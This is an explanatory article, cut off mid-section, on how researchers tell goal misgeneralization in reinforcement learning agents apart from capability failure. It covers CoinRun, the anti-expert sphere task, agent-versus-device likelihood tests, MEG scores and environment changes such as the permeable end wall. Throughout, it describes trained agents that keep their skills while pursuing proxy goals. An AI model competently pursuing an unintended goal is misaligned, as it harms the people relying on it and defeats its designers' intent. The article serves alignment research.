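# Wrong goal or lost skill: how to diagnose an agent that fails when its environment is changed

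## In what two ways can an agent fail when its environment is changed?

Reinforcement learning uses rewards to train software called an agent. The agent acts in an environment, such as a game, a maze or a simulated room, and receives a numerical reward that depends on what it does. Over many attempts, the training process adjusts the agent so that it collects more reward. The learned rule by which the agent chooses an action in each situation is called its policy. Designers choose the reward to make the agent pursue a particular goal, called the intended goal.

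An agent that did well in training often does badly once its environment changes, and it can fail in two ways. Its skills may stop working, which is a capability failure (some authors call it "capability misgeneralization"). Or it may keep its skills but use them to pursue something other than the intended goal, which researchers call goal misgeneralization.

### One agent, both failures

*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes a single agent that fails in both ways. Another research team had built the agent to learn by watching others. It moves through a simulated 3D world with obstacles and coloured spheres, and its task is to visit the spheres in a certain order. The order changes with each episode (one run of the task), and the agent is not told what it is. The agent receives a positive reward for visiting the correct next sphere and a negative reward for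 visiting a wrong one, and it can observe the rewards it has received so far.

In training, an "expert" bot often shared this world and visited the spheres in the right order. The agent could have found the order by trial and error, but following the expert was easier. It learned to follow the bot and to remember the order after the bot left partway through an episode. By the end of training, it typically visited the spheres correctly on the first try.

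Shah and colleagues tested the agent under two different changes. When they flipped its view vertically, it got stuck near the top of the map and did nothing coherent, which is a capability failure. In the other test, they left the view unchanged and replaced the expert with an "anti-expert", a bot that always goes to a wrong sphere next. The agent still found its way around the obstacles, but it followed the anti-expert from one wrong sphere to another and collected negative reward, even though it could observe those rewards. Ideally, it would have followed the anti-expert for a sphere or two, observed the negative reward, and started to explore.

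The second failure led to a much lower reward than the first. An agent that does nothing in this world, or acts at random, usually ends with a reward of 0 or 1. When the trained agent followed the anti-expert, it did far worse than a random policy, and it could do so only because it was still good at following.

The reward depended only on the agent's own visits to the spheres, not on whether it followed its partner, so the designers had not specified the wrong reward. Following the partner was a proxy, a behavior that matched the intended goal in training but can stop matching it later. While every partner was an expert, a policy of following the partner and a policy of finding the right order would both have scored well.

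The flipped view and the anti-expert are both perturbations, which are deliberate changes to one factor of the environment, made to see how the agent's behaviour responds. Both cause a distribution shift, a difference between the situations the agent trained in and those it now faces. Only the anti-expert makes the proxy conflict with the intended goal. Flipping the view can expose a broken skill, but the expert still leads the right way, so following it would not reveal a wrong goal.

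*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) defines this difference formally. In a game or maze with many levels, a level is distinguishing if pursuing the proxy leads to a different result from pursuing the intended goal. Let α be the probability that a level is distinguishing in training and β the same probability in deployment, with 0 ≤ α < β ≤ 1. The shift is "proxy-distinguishing" when most training levels are not distinguishing and most deployment levels are. The worrying case is when α is very close to zero and β is very close to one. The training rewards then contain almost no information about which goal the agent has learned, but its results in deployment depend on that goal in nearly every level.

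### CoinRun

Much of the experimental work uses simpler worlds than this, often CoinRun, a platform game in the style of *Sonic*. Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018) introduced it in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* to measure how well agents cope with levels they have never seen. The character starts at the far left and a single coin lies at the far right, with fixed and moving obstacles in between that kill the character on contact. The coin is the only source of reward, and a level ends when the agent dies, takes the coin or reaches 1,000 time steps. A program generates the levels, so there is no practical limit to their number.

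Cobbe and colleagues found that agents trained on fewer than 4,000 levels did markedly worse on new levels than on their training levels, and that a gap remained even at 16,000. They were measuring skill, and their design could hardly have detected anything else, because the coin lay at the right-hand end of the test levels, as in training. A policy that went for the coin would have earned the same reward as one that went for the end of the level.

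In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained agents on levels with a coin always at the right-hand end, next to a wall, then tested them on levels where the coin was at a random spot within reach. The agents still dealt with the enemies and obstacles and ran to the end of the level, but they mostly ignored the coin. The result held across several training runs from different random starting points, and Shah and colleagues reproduced it with a different training algorithm.

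CoinRun agents can also fail in the other way. In the slides for their conference talk, Langosco and colleagues change the game's contrast to corrupt the agent's view, and describe the result as a capability failure.

An agent rewarded only for reaching the coin can learn to run right instead. Langosco and colleagues give two conditions that must hold for this failure, called goal misgeneralization, to occur. First, training must be varied enough to produce robust skills, since otherwise the agent tends to memorize sequences of moves that break under any change. Second, there must be a proxy that correlates with the intended goal in training but not afterwards. Even when both conditions hold, whether the agent fails this way depends on which goal is easier to learn. The proxy may be easier because it rests on simpler features or because the agent achieves it more often along the way. Varying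 the layout of the levels protects skill, but does not by itself break the correlation between the coin and the wall.

### Where the distinction comes from

The distinction predates the experiments. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, separated "benign" failures, in which a system meets a situation it cannot handle and performs poorly, from "malign" ones, in which it stays competent but serves an unintended goal. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) made a similar distinction for a narrower case, trained systems that themselves search for actions scoring well on some internal objective. They warned that in new situations such a system's "capabilities might generalize while its objective does not".

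Their illustration is a maze task in which the agent earns 1 for reaching a door and 0 otherwise. Every door in training is red, so "reach a door" and "reach something red" are the same objective on those mazes. The new mazes have blue doors and some red objects that are not doors. The agent might reliably find the blue door, or it might fail by finding the red objects just as reliably. They add in a footnote that it might also fail to generalize at all, which is the second kind of failure.

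A few months later, Mikulik (2019) wrote a short note on this contrast, *2-D Robustness*, linking it to Christiano's benign and malign failures. From the contrast he concludes that robustness has two axes, "something like" capabilities and alignment, whereas people usually treat it as one quantity, the degree to which a system keeps working in unfamiliar situations. More robustness is always better on the one-dimensional view, but on Mikulik's, robust capabilities are good only insofar as the system's objective stays matched to the intended one. For some systems, he writes, we may prefer total confusion in a new situation to competence at the wrong objective. For example, a confused agent beside the anti-expert would have lost less than the sphere-visiting agent did.

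Mikulik also admits that neither axis of his two-dimensional picture has an obvious metric yet, whereas one-dimensional robustness can be measured by the drop in performance between familiar and unfamiliar situations. In the comments, a reader, William_S, suggested measuring capability by inferring from the agent's behaviour in the new setting which reward it seems to be pursuing, training a fresh system until it does equally well on that reward, and counting the training steps. The idea is neat, but one must work out the goal, which is half of the diagnosis, before measuring the skill.

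The longer discussion under *2-D Robustness* raises a more basic doubt, that perhaps every capability failure could be redescribed as a failure of the objective. One commenter concedes that behaviour doesn't divide neatly into capabilities and preferences without added assumptions, but argues that in practice people can often guess which has gone wrong, for example by fine-tuning a system (training it a little further) or prompting it differently. The commenter also expects capability failures to fade as systems grow and alignment failures to get worse. That is a conjecture, but it explains why people would want separate labels for the two.

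When Langosco et al. and Shah et al. studied the idea in experiments, they dropped the assumption that the agent searches internally for ways to reach an objective. Shah et al. state that their definition does not require the model to represent a goal or to have a "desire" to pursue it. In this usage, a failing agent's alternative goal is whichever unintended goal best describes its behavior.

The distinction between capability failures and goal misgeneralization is still used, with reservations. It classifies failures by outward behaviour, and a single internal defect can cause either kind. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calls the distinction "a sensible abstraction from a behavioral standpoint" and then describes such a defect in agents that plan by proposing targets for themselves and estimating whether they can reach them. If those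 estimates are wrong, the agent misjudges its own abilities and is also more likely to favour targets it should have rejected. Correcting the estimates therefore reduces both kinds of failure.

### Why a low score does not settle the matter

A CoinRun agent gets no reward whether it dies at the first obstacle or crosses the whole level unharmed but misses the coin. Average reward therefore cannot distinguish these two failures, even over thousands of levels. Langosco and colleagues counted outcomes instead. They recorded a capability failure when the agent died or got stuck, and goal misgeneralization when it reached the end without the coin.

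A middling score can also mislead. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the *CoinRun* experiment in a paper that promotes a remedy from the company Aligned AI. Their standard agent, trained with the coin at the right, picked up the moved coin in 59.13% of 50,000 test levels. A crude program that switches at random between moving right, jumping right and moving down to the right got the coin 55.50% of the time, because the coin is often in the way. Without this base rate, which is how often a result would occur by accident, the agent's score could be mistaken for that of an agent that pursues the coin clumsily. Armstrong and colleagues think the remaining 3.63 percentage points plausibly reflect only skill at avoiding monsters, lava and dead ends. When they looked at the agent's behaviour, they found it in one level jumping endlessly against the right-hand wall with the coin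 in view behind it.

The score sometimes hints at which failure occurred. An agent that scores far worse than random action, as the one behind the anti-expert did, is unlikely to have simply lost its skill. But this hint is available only where the environment penalizes pursuing the proxy, so it is absent in CoinRun, which has no negative rewards.

The diagnosis therefore has to rest on other evidence, including signs that the agent is pursuing a coherent, identifiable alternative goal. The description of that goal should do more than restate the agent's movements. Hubinger and colleagues point out that even a bottle cap has an objective in the empty sense of behaving like a bottle cap, and researchers have devised formal tests to rule out such cases. The proposed goal should also keep predicting what the agent does when experimenters change the environment again. For example, "move right"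 and "move to the wall" both fit an ordinary CoinRun run, so experimenters have to change the environment further to tell them apart.

Finally, Shah and colleagues call a failure goal misgeneralization only if the agent still has the skill to achieve the intended goal in the changed environment. A test of this may be called a capability control. Their own example shows why such a test is needed. The agent following the anti-expert could clearly still navigate, but the intended goal also required it to react to the penalties, stop following the anti-expert and explore. Shah and colleagues argue that this was "straightforward in principle", since the agent receives its rewards as observations. An experiment would be needed to show whether this particular agent could have done it in practice, with a misleading partner beside it.

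## When does heading for another place show that the agent has a goal?

A diagnosis of goal misgeneralization needs a test that some behaviour would fail. An agent that misses its target always ends up somewhere else, so whatever it did, an observer could claim that it was heading there all along. Langosco and colleagues based their test on a method from *Agents and Devices* by Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), which compares two ways of predicting the same behaviour.

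### Agents and devices

The philosopher Daniel Dennett distinguished between explaining a system mechanically and explaining it as a rational agent with beliefs and goals. Orseau and colleagues discuss three of his examples. Newton's laws directly predict that a falling stone follows a parabola, which a goal of reaching the ground doesn't explain. For a neural network that plays Go well, the goal is the better explanation, because "it wants to win at Go" is short and a mechanical description would be mostly a long list of arbitrary-looking numbers. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "start heating if it is too cold" and "keep the room near the set temperature" are about equally simple.

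To turn this into a calculation, Orseau and colleagues define a device as a rule that gives the probability of each next action from what the system has observed and done so far. They describe an agent by a goal, and assume that it usually takes one of the best actions for that goal. Each device and each goal assigns a probability to a trajectory, which is the record of observations and actions in one run. Nobody knows beforehand which device or which goal is the right one, so the method averages over all the candidates. In Langosco and colleagues' notation, the two averages for a trajectory τ are:

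p_agt(τ) = Σ_R p_agt(τ | R) · η_agt(R)

p_dev(τ) = Σ_d p_dev(τ | d) · η_dev(d)

The first is the agent mixture, where R ranges over reward functions that represent possible goals. The second is the device mixture, where d ranges over possible devices. Each η is a prior, the weight a candidate has before anyone looks at the trajectory.

Under their Definition 2.1, a policy misgeneralizes its goal if its reward in the changed environment is low and p_agt(τ) is greater than p_dev(τ) on average over the trajectories it produces there. Bayes' rule also gives each goal a probability proportional to p_agt(τ | R) · η_agt(R), so the same calculation can identify the alternative goal.

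Orseau and colleagues tried the method on a triangle moving through a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons, which were the possible goals. A device could react only to its own last move and the kind of cell in front of it, which still allows about 10¹⁴ deterministic rules. The agent hypotheses allowed for mistakes by having the agent take a best action with probability 1 − ε and some other action otherwise. The method averages over every ε from 0 to 1, so it does not presuppose any level of skill.

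The scores are negative natural logarithms of the trajectories' probabilities, which are tiny for long trajectories, so a lower score means a better prediction. When the triangle ran in circles for 25 steps, the device mixture scored 18.01 and the agent mixture 37.48. When it followed the walls, the scores were 20.09 and 45.55. The rule "turn right when there is a wall in front" predicts the wall-follower's path much better than the goal of avoiding walls does, although Orseau and colleagues admit that one is tempted to say "it wants to avoid walls". When the triangle went straight to the magenta balloon, the agent mixture predicted its path better, scoring 11.31 to the device mixture's 18.16.

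The agent mixture also won, by 72.04 to 83.53, when the triangle took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon by a route that needed only 36. This result exposes a gap in Definition 2.1. Suppose the blue balloon had been the intended goal and a time limit had ended the run one step before the triangle arrived. The reward would have been zero and the agent mixture would still have won, so both conditions of the definition would hold, even though the triangle was pursuing the right goal, only slowly. Langosco and colleagues say in their informal description that the agent must appear to optimize a different reward, but the formal conditions leave this out, so one also has to check which goal the calculation favours.

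An agent's movement towards another place sometimes doesn't show which goal it has. In another of Orseau and colleagues' runs, the triangle changed its destination partway. Its moves between steps 3 and 19 were evidence against the magenta balloon being its goal, but they did not show which of the other three it was after. Behaviour like this can look purposeful before there is any goal to attribute to the agent, and a diagnosis of goal misgeneralization requires one.

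### The gridworld test

Langosco and colleagues checked their definition in a grid of 20 by 20 squares, in which any accessible square could be the goal. They didn't train any agents for this. They wrote scripts that produced four types of trajectory, each from a random starting square:

- Under training conditions, the script takes the shortest path to a goal at a fixed location.
- For goal misgeneralization, the goal moves to a random square but the script still takes the shortest path to the old location.
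- For capability failure, the goal stays where it was and the script makes 50 random moves. If it happens to cross the shortest path from the original start to the goal, it follows that path to the end, like a policy that has memorized one route.
- For a robust agent, the goal moves and the script takes the shortest path to its new location.

| Trajectory | −log p_agt | −log p_dev | Probability of "agent" |
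|---|---|---|---|
| Training conditions | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Goal misgeneralization | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| Capability failure | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
| Robust | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

The last column can be calculated from the other two. If "agent" and "device" are equally probable at the start, the probability of "agent" is p_agt / (p_agt + p_dev). This equals 1 / (1 + e^(A − B)), where A is −log p_agt and B is −log p_dev. For goal misgeneralization, A − B is −15.9, so the trajectory is about eight million times more probable under the agent mixture than under the device mixture. For the capability failure, A − B is 3, which gives a probability of 0.047. The published value of 0.0674 corresponds to a difference of about 2.63, so the printed 72 and 69 are evidently rounded to whole numbers.

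The misgeneralizing and the robust trajectories get the same verdict, since both head efficiently for a square. Only the reward separates them.

The "device" verdict on the capability failure is less informative than it seems, because neither mixture predicts the random moves better than guessing. Guessing that all four moves are equally likely would score 50 × ln 4, or about 69.3, on 50 random moves. The device mixture does no better than that, and it wins only because the agent mixture does slightly worse. Orseau and colleagues found the same with a random walk of 100 steps, which scored 141.64 as a device and 144.11 as an agent, while guessing would have scored 138.6. They point out that random behaviour is hard to explain either way.

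The test shows that the formula can tell perfect shortest paths from random moves, but an agent with broken skills needn't move randomly. Langosco and colleagues describe the failing policy in their illustration as getting stuck, which can be very predictable, yet their script moves at random. They also did not apply the formula to their trained agents in *CoinRun* and other games. They concede that a useful prior over goals is generally hard to define and that the computation soon becomes intractable in large environments. Instead, they proposed an alternative goal for each game and argued that showing a plausible one exists was enough.

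### Measuring how goal-directed a policy is

A later method, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), gives a degree of goal-directedness instead of a choice between two labels. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) defines it as how much better one can predict a policy's actions by assuming that the policy pursues a certain goal than by guessing at random.

The goal takes the form of a utility function U, which assigns a number to each outcome. For every average utility that some policy could achieve, from the worst to the best, one constructs the most random policy that achieves exactly that average. (Entropy is a measure of randomness, hence the name.) These model policies represent pursuit of the goal at every level of competence, with as few further assumptions as possible. The score of the observed policy π is the accuracy of the best model, minus the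 accuracy of random guessing:

MEG_U(π) = max over π′ in Π_U of E_π [ Σ_D ( log π′(D | Pa_D) − log(1/|dom(D)|) ) ]

Here Π_U is the set of model policies, D is a decision, Pa_D is the information D depends on, and |dom(D)| is the number of options for D. E_π is the average over what happens when the observed policy acts.

In MacDermott and colleagues' example, a mouse is in the middle of a corridor with cheese either to its left or to its right. It sees the cheese and moves towards it 80% of the time. Utility is +1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it. The best model predicts a move towards the cheese with probability 0.8, so the average logarithm of the probabilities it gives to the mouse's actual moves is 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2, or −0.50. Guessing between two directions gives ln 0.5, or −0.69. The mouse's score is the difference, 0.19. If the mouse always goes to the cheese,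 the best model predicts every move with certainty, so its average logarithm is 0 and the score is 0.69, the highest possible for one choice between two options.

A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69. MacDermott and colleagues note that consistently achieving the worst outcome is as unlikely to be an accident as consistently achieving the best. To tell the two apart, they suggest putting a minus sign on the scores of policies that do worse than random.

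Multiplying a utility function by a constant, or adding one to it, does not change the score. If the agent's decisions cannot affect the outcome, the score is zero. However, the maximum score grows with the number of decisions and options, because a longer task offers more opportunities to see evidence of a goal. A score of 5 may therefore be high in one maze and low in another.

All this assumes we have a candidate goal, which is the known-utility version. In the unknown-utility version, we specify a class of utility functions, compute the score for each and keep the highest score. We can also name just a target variable, such as whether the mouse gets the cheese, and consider every utility function that depends on it. For the mouse there are effectively three utility functions, one that favours getting the cheese, one that favours not getting it and one that is indifferent.

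A theorem in the paper shows that if an agent can influence the final outcome only through certain intermediate states, it must appear at least as goal-directed towards those states as towards the outcome. For example, if a mouse can reach the cheese only through a door, a mouse that wants the cheese will also appear to want the door. Distinguishing between these possible goals requires further changes to the environment.

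### When the best-fitting goal is the wrong one

MacDermott and colleagues tried both versions in CliffWorld, a 4-by-10 grid. The agent starts in the top left corner and has to reach the top right corner while avoiding a cliff along the top row. Wind sometimes blows it an extra square up. It gets +10 on the goal square, −10 on a cliff square and −1 anywhere else. For the unknown-utility version, they used a small neural network to search for the utility function over squares that best predicted the agent's policy.

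In one experiment, MacDermott and colleagues made the task easier by enlarging the goal region from one square to two, three and then four, and scored an optimal policy for each size. Goal-directedness towards the real reward fell from 37.8 to 21.4 and then 16.8, before rising slightly to 18.9 for the largest region. They explain that when many policies do well on a goal, doing well on it is weaker evidence that a policy is optimized for it. The unknown-utility score stayed between 32 and 36. An optimal policy heads for the nearest goal squares, so a utility function that rewards only those squares predicts the policy better than the real reward does. For the largest region, that utility function scored 35.4.

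The other experiment replaced a growing share of the optimal moves with random ones. Both scores fell towards zero, as they should, but at very different rates. At a random-move setting of 0.1, the lowest tested, the policy scored 2.4 on the real reward and 26.1 on the best-fitting utility function. The policies in both experiments came from the real reward, so the right answer was known, but the search found another goal that fitted much better.

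Choosing a goal after watching the behaviour is risky because the goal can be made to fit whatever the agent did. MacDermott and colleagues write that, in the extreme case, every deterministic policy is maximally goal-directed towards its own actions if the class of utility functions is rich enough. They avoid this by letting utility depend on states, such as the agent's position, but not on its actions. This does not fully solve the problem for diagnosis, because "be in this corner" is also a goal about position.

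### Stuck agents and memorized routes

Agents often get stuck. *Auxiliary Tasks and Exploration Enable ObjectNav* (2021) studied trained agents that had to find a given kind of object, such as a bed, in large and complex environments. They succeeded about 55% of the time. The paper classified one agent's failures over 300 episodes. In some episodes, the agent circled repeatedly inside one room. In others, it was trapped where it started by debris left from the reconstruction of the scene, or it got stuck close to the object. Sometimes it saw the object, approached it and went past. That resembles a *CoinRun* agent running past the coin, but nothing suggests that the agent was trying to reach another place.

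Language models also loop through the same parts of a maze. In *MazeEval* (2025), every failure came from a model revisiting the same cell ten or more times rather than running out of moves. Claude Opus 4 averaged 6.8 backtracks in 5 by 5 mazes and 68.6 in 12 by 12 mazes.

Some reports do not make clear what the agents did instead of reaching the goal. In *Uncovering Surprising Behaviors in Reinforcement Learning via Worst-Case Analysis*, Ruderman, Everett and colleagues searched for 3D maze layouts on which agents failed, using agents that navigated at human level on average. The agents failed to find the goal even in some surprisingly simple mazes, and agents with quite different architectures failed in the same mazes. Either a shared wrong goal or a shared weakness in navigation could produce that pattern.

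Suppose that a stuck agent spends 50 moves in the top left corner of an open 20 by 20 grid. Any square may be the goal, and the agent receives a reward for every step it spends on the goal. Moving up and moving left are both optimal for the goal "be in this corner", since the walls keep the agent where it is. Orseau and colleagues do not discuss this case, but their formulas can be used to work out how the formal tests would treat it.

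If the agent moves up every time, the device mixture has a much lower score, which means it fits better. The rule "after moving up against a wall, move up again" scores about 10.1. The agent mixture scores at least 38.6, because the goal doesn't determine which of the two moves the agent will make.

Now suppose the agent jitters at random between up and left. The corner goal scores 44.6: 50 × ln 2 for the choice between two moves at each step, ln 51 for the unknown error rate, and ln 400 for picking one goal out of 400. The device mixture scores about 47.1, because it must learn separately after each kind of move that the agent never goes down or right. The probability of "agent" is then at least 0.93. With a low reward, the jittering agent meets both conditions of Definition 2.1, although it is just as stuck as the other agent.

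MEG would not distinguish the two agents. For both, the corner goal rules out two of the four moves at each step, which gives a score of about 34 or 35 out of a maximum of 69.3. MEG compares a goal with random guessing and does not test whether a simple mechanical rule would predict the behaviour better.

A memorized route causes a different kind of false positive. An agent trained with a fixed start and goal may have learned only a sequence of moves. If experimenters move the start, it may repeat those moves and end up wherever they lead. If nothing is in the way, its path can still be a shortest path to the square where it stops, so assuming that square was its goal predicts the path well. Orseau and colleagues' triangle illustrates this. It had no goal of its own when it went straight to the magenta balloon, because the experimenters chose its moves, but the method classified it as an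 agent with high confidence.

Starting the agent from different places helps, because an agent repeating a sequence of moves will then end up in different places, while one with a fixed destination will keep returning to the same place. Navigation researchers already vary the start for other reasons. In *A Critical Investigation of Deep Reinforcement Learning for Navigation* (2018), for instance, an agent that reached the goal restarted in the same maze from either a fixed or a random place.

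Definition 2.1 makes only partial use of such variation. It computes the agent mixture separately for each trajectory and then averages, so a different goal can explain each run. A policy that repeats memorized moves from ten starting points could count as an agent ten times, with ten different destinations. Requiring a single goal to explain all the runs could fix this. The goal might be a fixed square or a description such as "wherever the cheese is", which Langosco and colleagues include among their candidates.

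*Discovering Agents*, a post that defines agents in causal terms, uses a stricter test, in which an agent must adapt when its actions start to have different effects. A rock in a pipe might be exactly the right size to reduce the flow of water, but it fails the test because it would not change its size if the pipe were wider. The post adds that most reinforcement learning agents would change their policy only if retrained, so it counts the training process as the agent. That may be a sound definition of agency, but it is too strict for this diagnosis. The *CoinRun* agent that ran past the coin had a trained policy that no longer changed, and we need to find out what that policy steers towards.

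### Guarding against goals fitted afterwards

The best protection against fitting a goal to the behaviour afterwards is to name the alternative goal before the test. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* uses a maze in which a mouse searches for cheese that usually lies in the top left corner during training, so that "go to the top left corner" is a proxy goal by design. If the mouse later passes the cheese and goes to that corner, its behaviour confirms a prediction. Getting stuck in the bottom right corner would not confirm it, however well "be in the bottom right corner" describes the behaviour. Training rarely, if ever, rewarded going there, so there is also little reason to think the agent learned that goal.

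A goal that is already well supported can explain why an agent gets stuck. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent in a maze with keys and chests, where it earned reward only for opening chests and each chest used up a key. There were twice as many chests as keys in training, but twice as many keys as chests in the test. In the test, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before it opened the last chest. Sometimes it also spent the rest of an episode trying to reach the pictures of keys in the corner of the screen, which showed how many it was carrying. That behaviour would look like a broken skill on its own, but together with the detours for real keys, it fits an agent that is after keys. The full description of the goal is "collect as many keys as possible, while sometimes visiting chests", and the second half looks like it was added to fit what the agent did.

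Reaching another place is also stronger evidence of a goal when that place is harder to reach. If an agent starts two squares from a corner and ends up in it, that is very weak evidence. An accident is much less likely if the agent crosses a whole maze to the same corner by nearly the shortest route, and does so in maze after maze. Similarly, in the CliffWorld scores, success was weaker evidence when the goal region was larger. Poor execution doesn't rule out a goal, as the slow trip to the blue balloon shows, but it means that a harder task or more runs are needed for equally strong evidence.

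To judge what an agent's arrival at a place shows about its goal, we need to know how often it would get there by accident. Langosco and colleagues calculated how often a *CoinRun* agent would run into the coin if it couldn't see it. Even the agents that had only ever seen the coin at the end of the level missed it somewhat less often than an agent that couldn't see it would. It is therefore a slight exaggeration to say that these agents ignore the coin, although they clearly weren't pursuing it reliably.

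The alternative also needs a base rate. In another maze, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. Apart from occasionally getting stuck in a corner, it went to the gem 89% of the time in a sample of 102. They excluded cases where it had to cross the red line to reach the gem, since touching the line on the way would not show which it preferred. An agent with no preference would choose the gem about half the time, so 89% is strong evidence that this one preferred the gem.

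Whether an agent counts as having a goal also depends on which goals researchers consider. Orseau and colleagues chose four by hand, while Langosco and colleagues allowed every accessible square in the grid. The more goals researchers allow, the easier it is to find one that fits by chance. MacDermott and colleagues mention penalizing complicated utility functions as one remedy. The choice of devices, or mechanical rules, matters too. The stuck agent that jittered between two moves counted as goal-directed partly because the device mixture had to learn its habits from scratch. Including "move at random against the walls" as a ready-made rule could have reversed the verdict. In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue that any measurement of a system's agency must be relative to a frame of reference. A claim that an agent "has a goal" should therefore come with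 the list of goals and mechanical rules it was tested against.

A list that is too short causes the opposite error. If the agent is pursuing a goal that the researchers did not think to include, every candidate goal will predict the agent's behavior badly, and the agent will seem to have no goal. MacDermott and colleagues warn that a lack of evidence for goal-directedness does not necessarily mean a lack of goal-directedness. A low score is therefore not enough to diagnose a capability failure.

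## How do further changes to the environment show which goal it is?

To tell "move right" from "move to the wall" in *CoinRun*, experimenters need a change that makes each candidate goal lead to a different place. If the policy is broken, the agent's behavior can be predicted less precisely. It may end up somewhere different each time, freeze, or repeat a fixed series of moves regardless of where they lead.

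In *CoinRun*, two changes are enough to separate the main explanations:

| Explanation | Coin moved to mid-level | End wall made permeable |
|---|---|---|
| Go to the coin | Ends at the coin | Ends at the coin |
| Go to the wall | Passes the coin, ends at the wall | Stays at the wall or returns to it |
| Move right | Passes the coin, ends at the wall | Goes through the wall |
| Repeat memorized moves | Ends wherever those moves lead | Ends wherever those moves lead |
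| Broken skills | Dies or stalls in various places | Dies or stalls in various places |

Moving the coin doesn't show whether the agent's goal is "go to the wall" or "move right", but making the wall permeable does. Choosing environments that reveal a goal is itself a research problem. *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) studies a learner that tries to infer the reward function behind someone's behaviour by choosing the environments in which to observe them, instead of relying on whatever demonstrations it is given.

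A revealing change should also leave the task about as hard as before. Otherwise, a failure may only show that the new task was harder. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) mirrored, rotated and transposed grid mazes, and swapped the start with the goal. All four changes preserve the size of the grid, the density of walls and the length of the shortest path. None of them made a statistically significant difference to the agent's performance on any measure. Suppose instead that a mouse has always found its cheese in the top left corner, and that mirroring the maze moves the cheese to the top right. If the mouse still goes to the top left, the difficulty of the maze is a poor explanation for its failure.

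### Through the end wall

Langosco and colleagues ran the permeable-wall test on their *CoinRun* agent. A policy aimed at the wall should have stopped there, or turned back after overshooting. The agent reached the wall 114 times and went through it every time, so the true rate of stopping is probably below about 2.6% (the upper end of a 95% confidence interval). These figures leave out any runs in which the agent died on the way, so they describe only where the agent goes when it plays competently.

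Another part of the same agent assigned a high value to reaching the wall. The training method, PPO, uses two components. The actor is the policy itself, and the critic estimates how much reward is still to come from the current situation. Training uses those estimates to measure whether the actor's moves turned out better or worse than expected. In a typical run with the permeable wall, the critic's estimate peaked around time step 35, when the agent was just to the left of the wall. The actor kept moving the agent right, away from the position with the highest estimate.

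Langosco and colleagues tested whether the critic's value estimates depended on the coin or the end of the level by comparing them on 950 images from different stages of the levels, with and without a visible coin. The estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference at any stage. They also mapped which parts of the image influenced the estimate most. The end wall stood out at least as much as the coin, though they concede that the coin might still have had some influence.

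The reward was for the coin, but the critic tracked the wall and the actor moved right. Langosco and colleagues attribute the mismatch to different inductive biases, meaning that the two components tend towards different solutions even when they learn from the same experience. This might happen because the critic had to predict when reward was near, which a tall wall reliably indicated, while the actor had to choose a move, and the useful move was usually to the right. Nothing in training required the actor to learn what to do on the far side of a wall.

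So the critic's estimates cannot replace a behavioural test in a diagnosis. The critic plays no part in choosing actions after training, and anyone who inferred the agent's goal from its estimates would have predicted that the agent would stop. Langosco and colleagues add that such a mismatch could cause goal misgeneralization even if the critic had learned the correct values.

An agent would go through the permeable wall whether its goal was "move right" or "get to the far end of the level", so this test can't distinguish the two. *Reinforcement Learning Goal Misgeneralization* points out that these goals could lead to different behavior if the agent did not start at the left edge, or if the level ended somewhere other than on the right. "Move right" is also close to a mechanical rule. The agent has learned more than to hold down the right button, since a policy that did only that would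 soon die. But we can't tell from its skill at dodging obstacles whether it is trying to reach the end of the level or only to keep moving right.

### Many runs of one maze, or a few runs of many

The following example uses invented numbers to compare repeating a test with changing the environment again. An agent learned to find cheese in the top right corner of a maze, and the cheese is now somewhere else. In one experiment, researchers run the agent 100 times in a single maze, and it ends up in the top right corner 80 times. In another, they run it ten times in each of ten new mazes with different walls and starting squares, and it ends up in the top right corner 8 times in every maze, which is also 80 times out of 100.

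The agent may be heading for the corner and going wrong 20% of the time, or it may be repeating a memorized route and slipping 20% of the time. If the memorized route leads to the corner in the single maze, we would expect about 80 arrivals in 100 runs either way. The first experiment therefore can't distinguish the two explanations, even with a thousand more runs.

The explanations predict very different results in the ten new mazes. Suppose the memorized moves would lead to the corner by chance in one new maze out of ten. Researchers could find the real figure by replaying the recorded moves. The route explanation then predicts about eight arrivals in that maze and none in the other nine, or 8 out of 100 instead of 80. To produce the observed result, the route would have to lead to the corner in all ten mazes. If the mazes are independent, the probability of that is 0.1¹⁰, or one in ten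 billion.

If the changes were slight and the old route still worked in half of the new mazes, the probability would be 0.5¹⁰, about one in a thousand. This probability depends on how many different mazes there are and how much they differ. Extra runs in each maze only make the arrival rate for that maze more precise.

The result would not rule out every mechanical rule. "Go up or right whenever possible" needs no memorized route and might often reach the top right corner, although an agent following it would get stuck in dead ends. Running such rules through the same ten mazes would show whether they do as well as the agent. Armstrong and colleagues tested their crude program this way in *CoinRun*.

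How the arrivals are spread across the mazes also matters. Suppose the agent had reached the corner in all 10 runs in eight of the mazes and in none of the 10 runs in the other two, for the same total of 80. An agent with a steady 80% chance of reaching the corner would fail all ten runs in a given maze with probability 0.2¹⁰, or about one in ten million. Something about those two mazes must have changed either where the agent was heading or what it could do.

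### The gem and the line

A slightly wrong description of an agent's goal can fit its behavior in one test but not in the next. Langosco and colleagues' agent preferred the yellow gem to the red line, so the obvious description is that it goes for yellow things, whatever their shape.

In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) tested that description on more than 1,000 agents of their own. They first noticed that the original maze game shrinks each image before the agent receives it, which made lines invisible about half the time but gems only about a fifth of the time. An agent might therefore have gone to the gem because it could not see the line. They built a simpler version with pure colours and 5 by 5 mazes, and removed the dead ends so that an agent never had to cross one object to reach the other.

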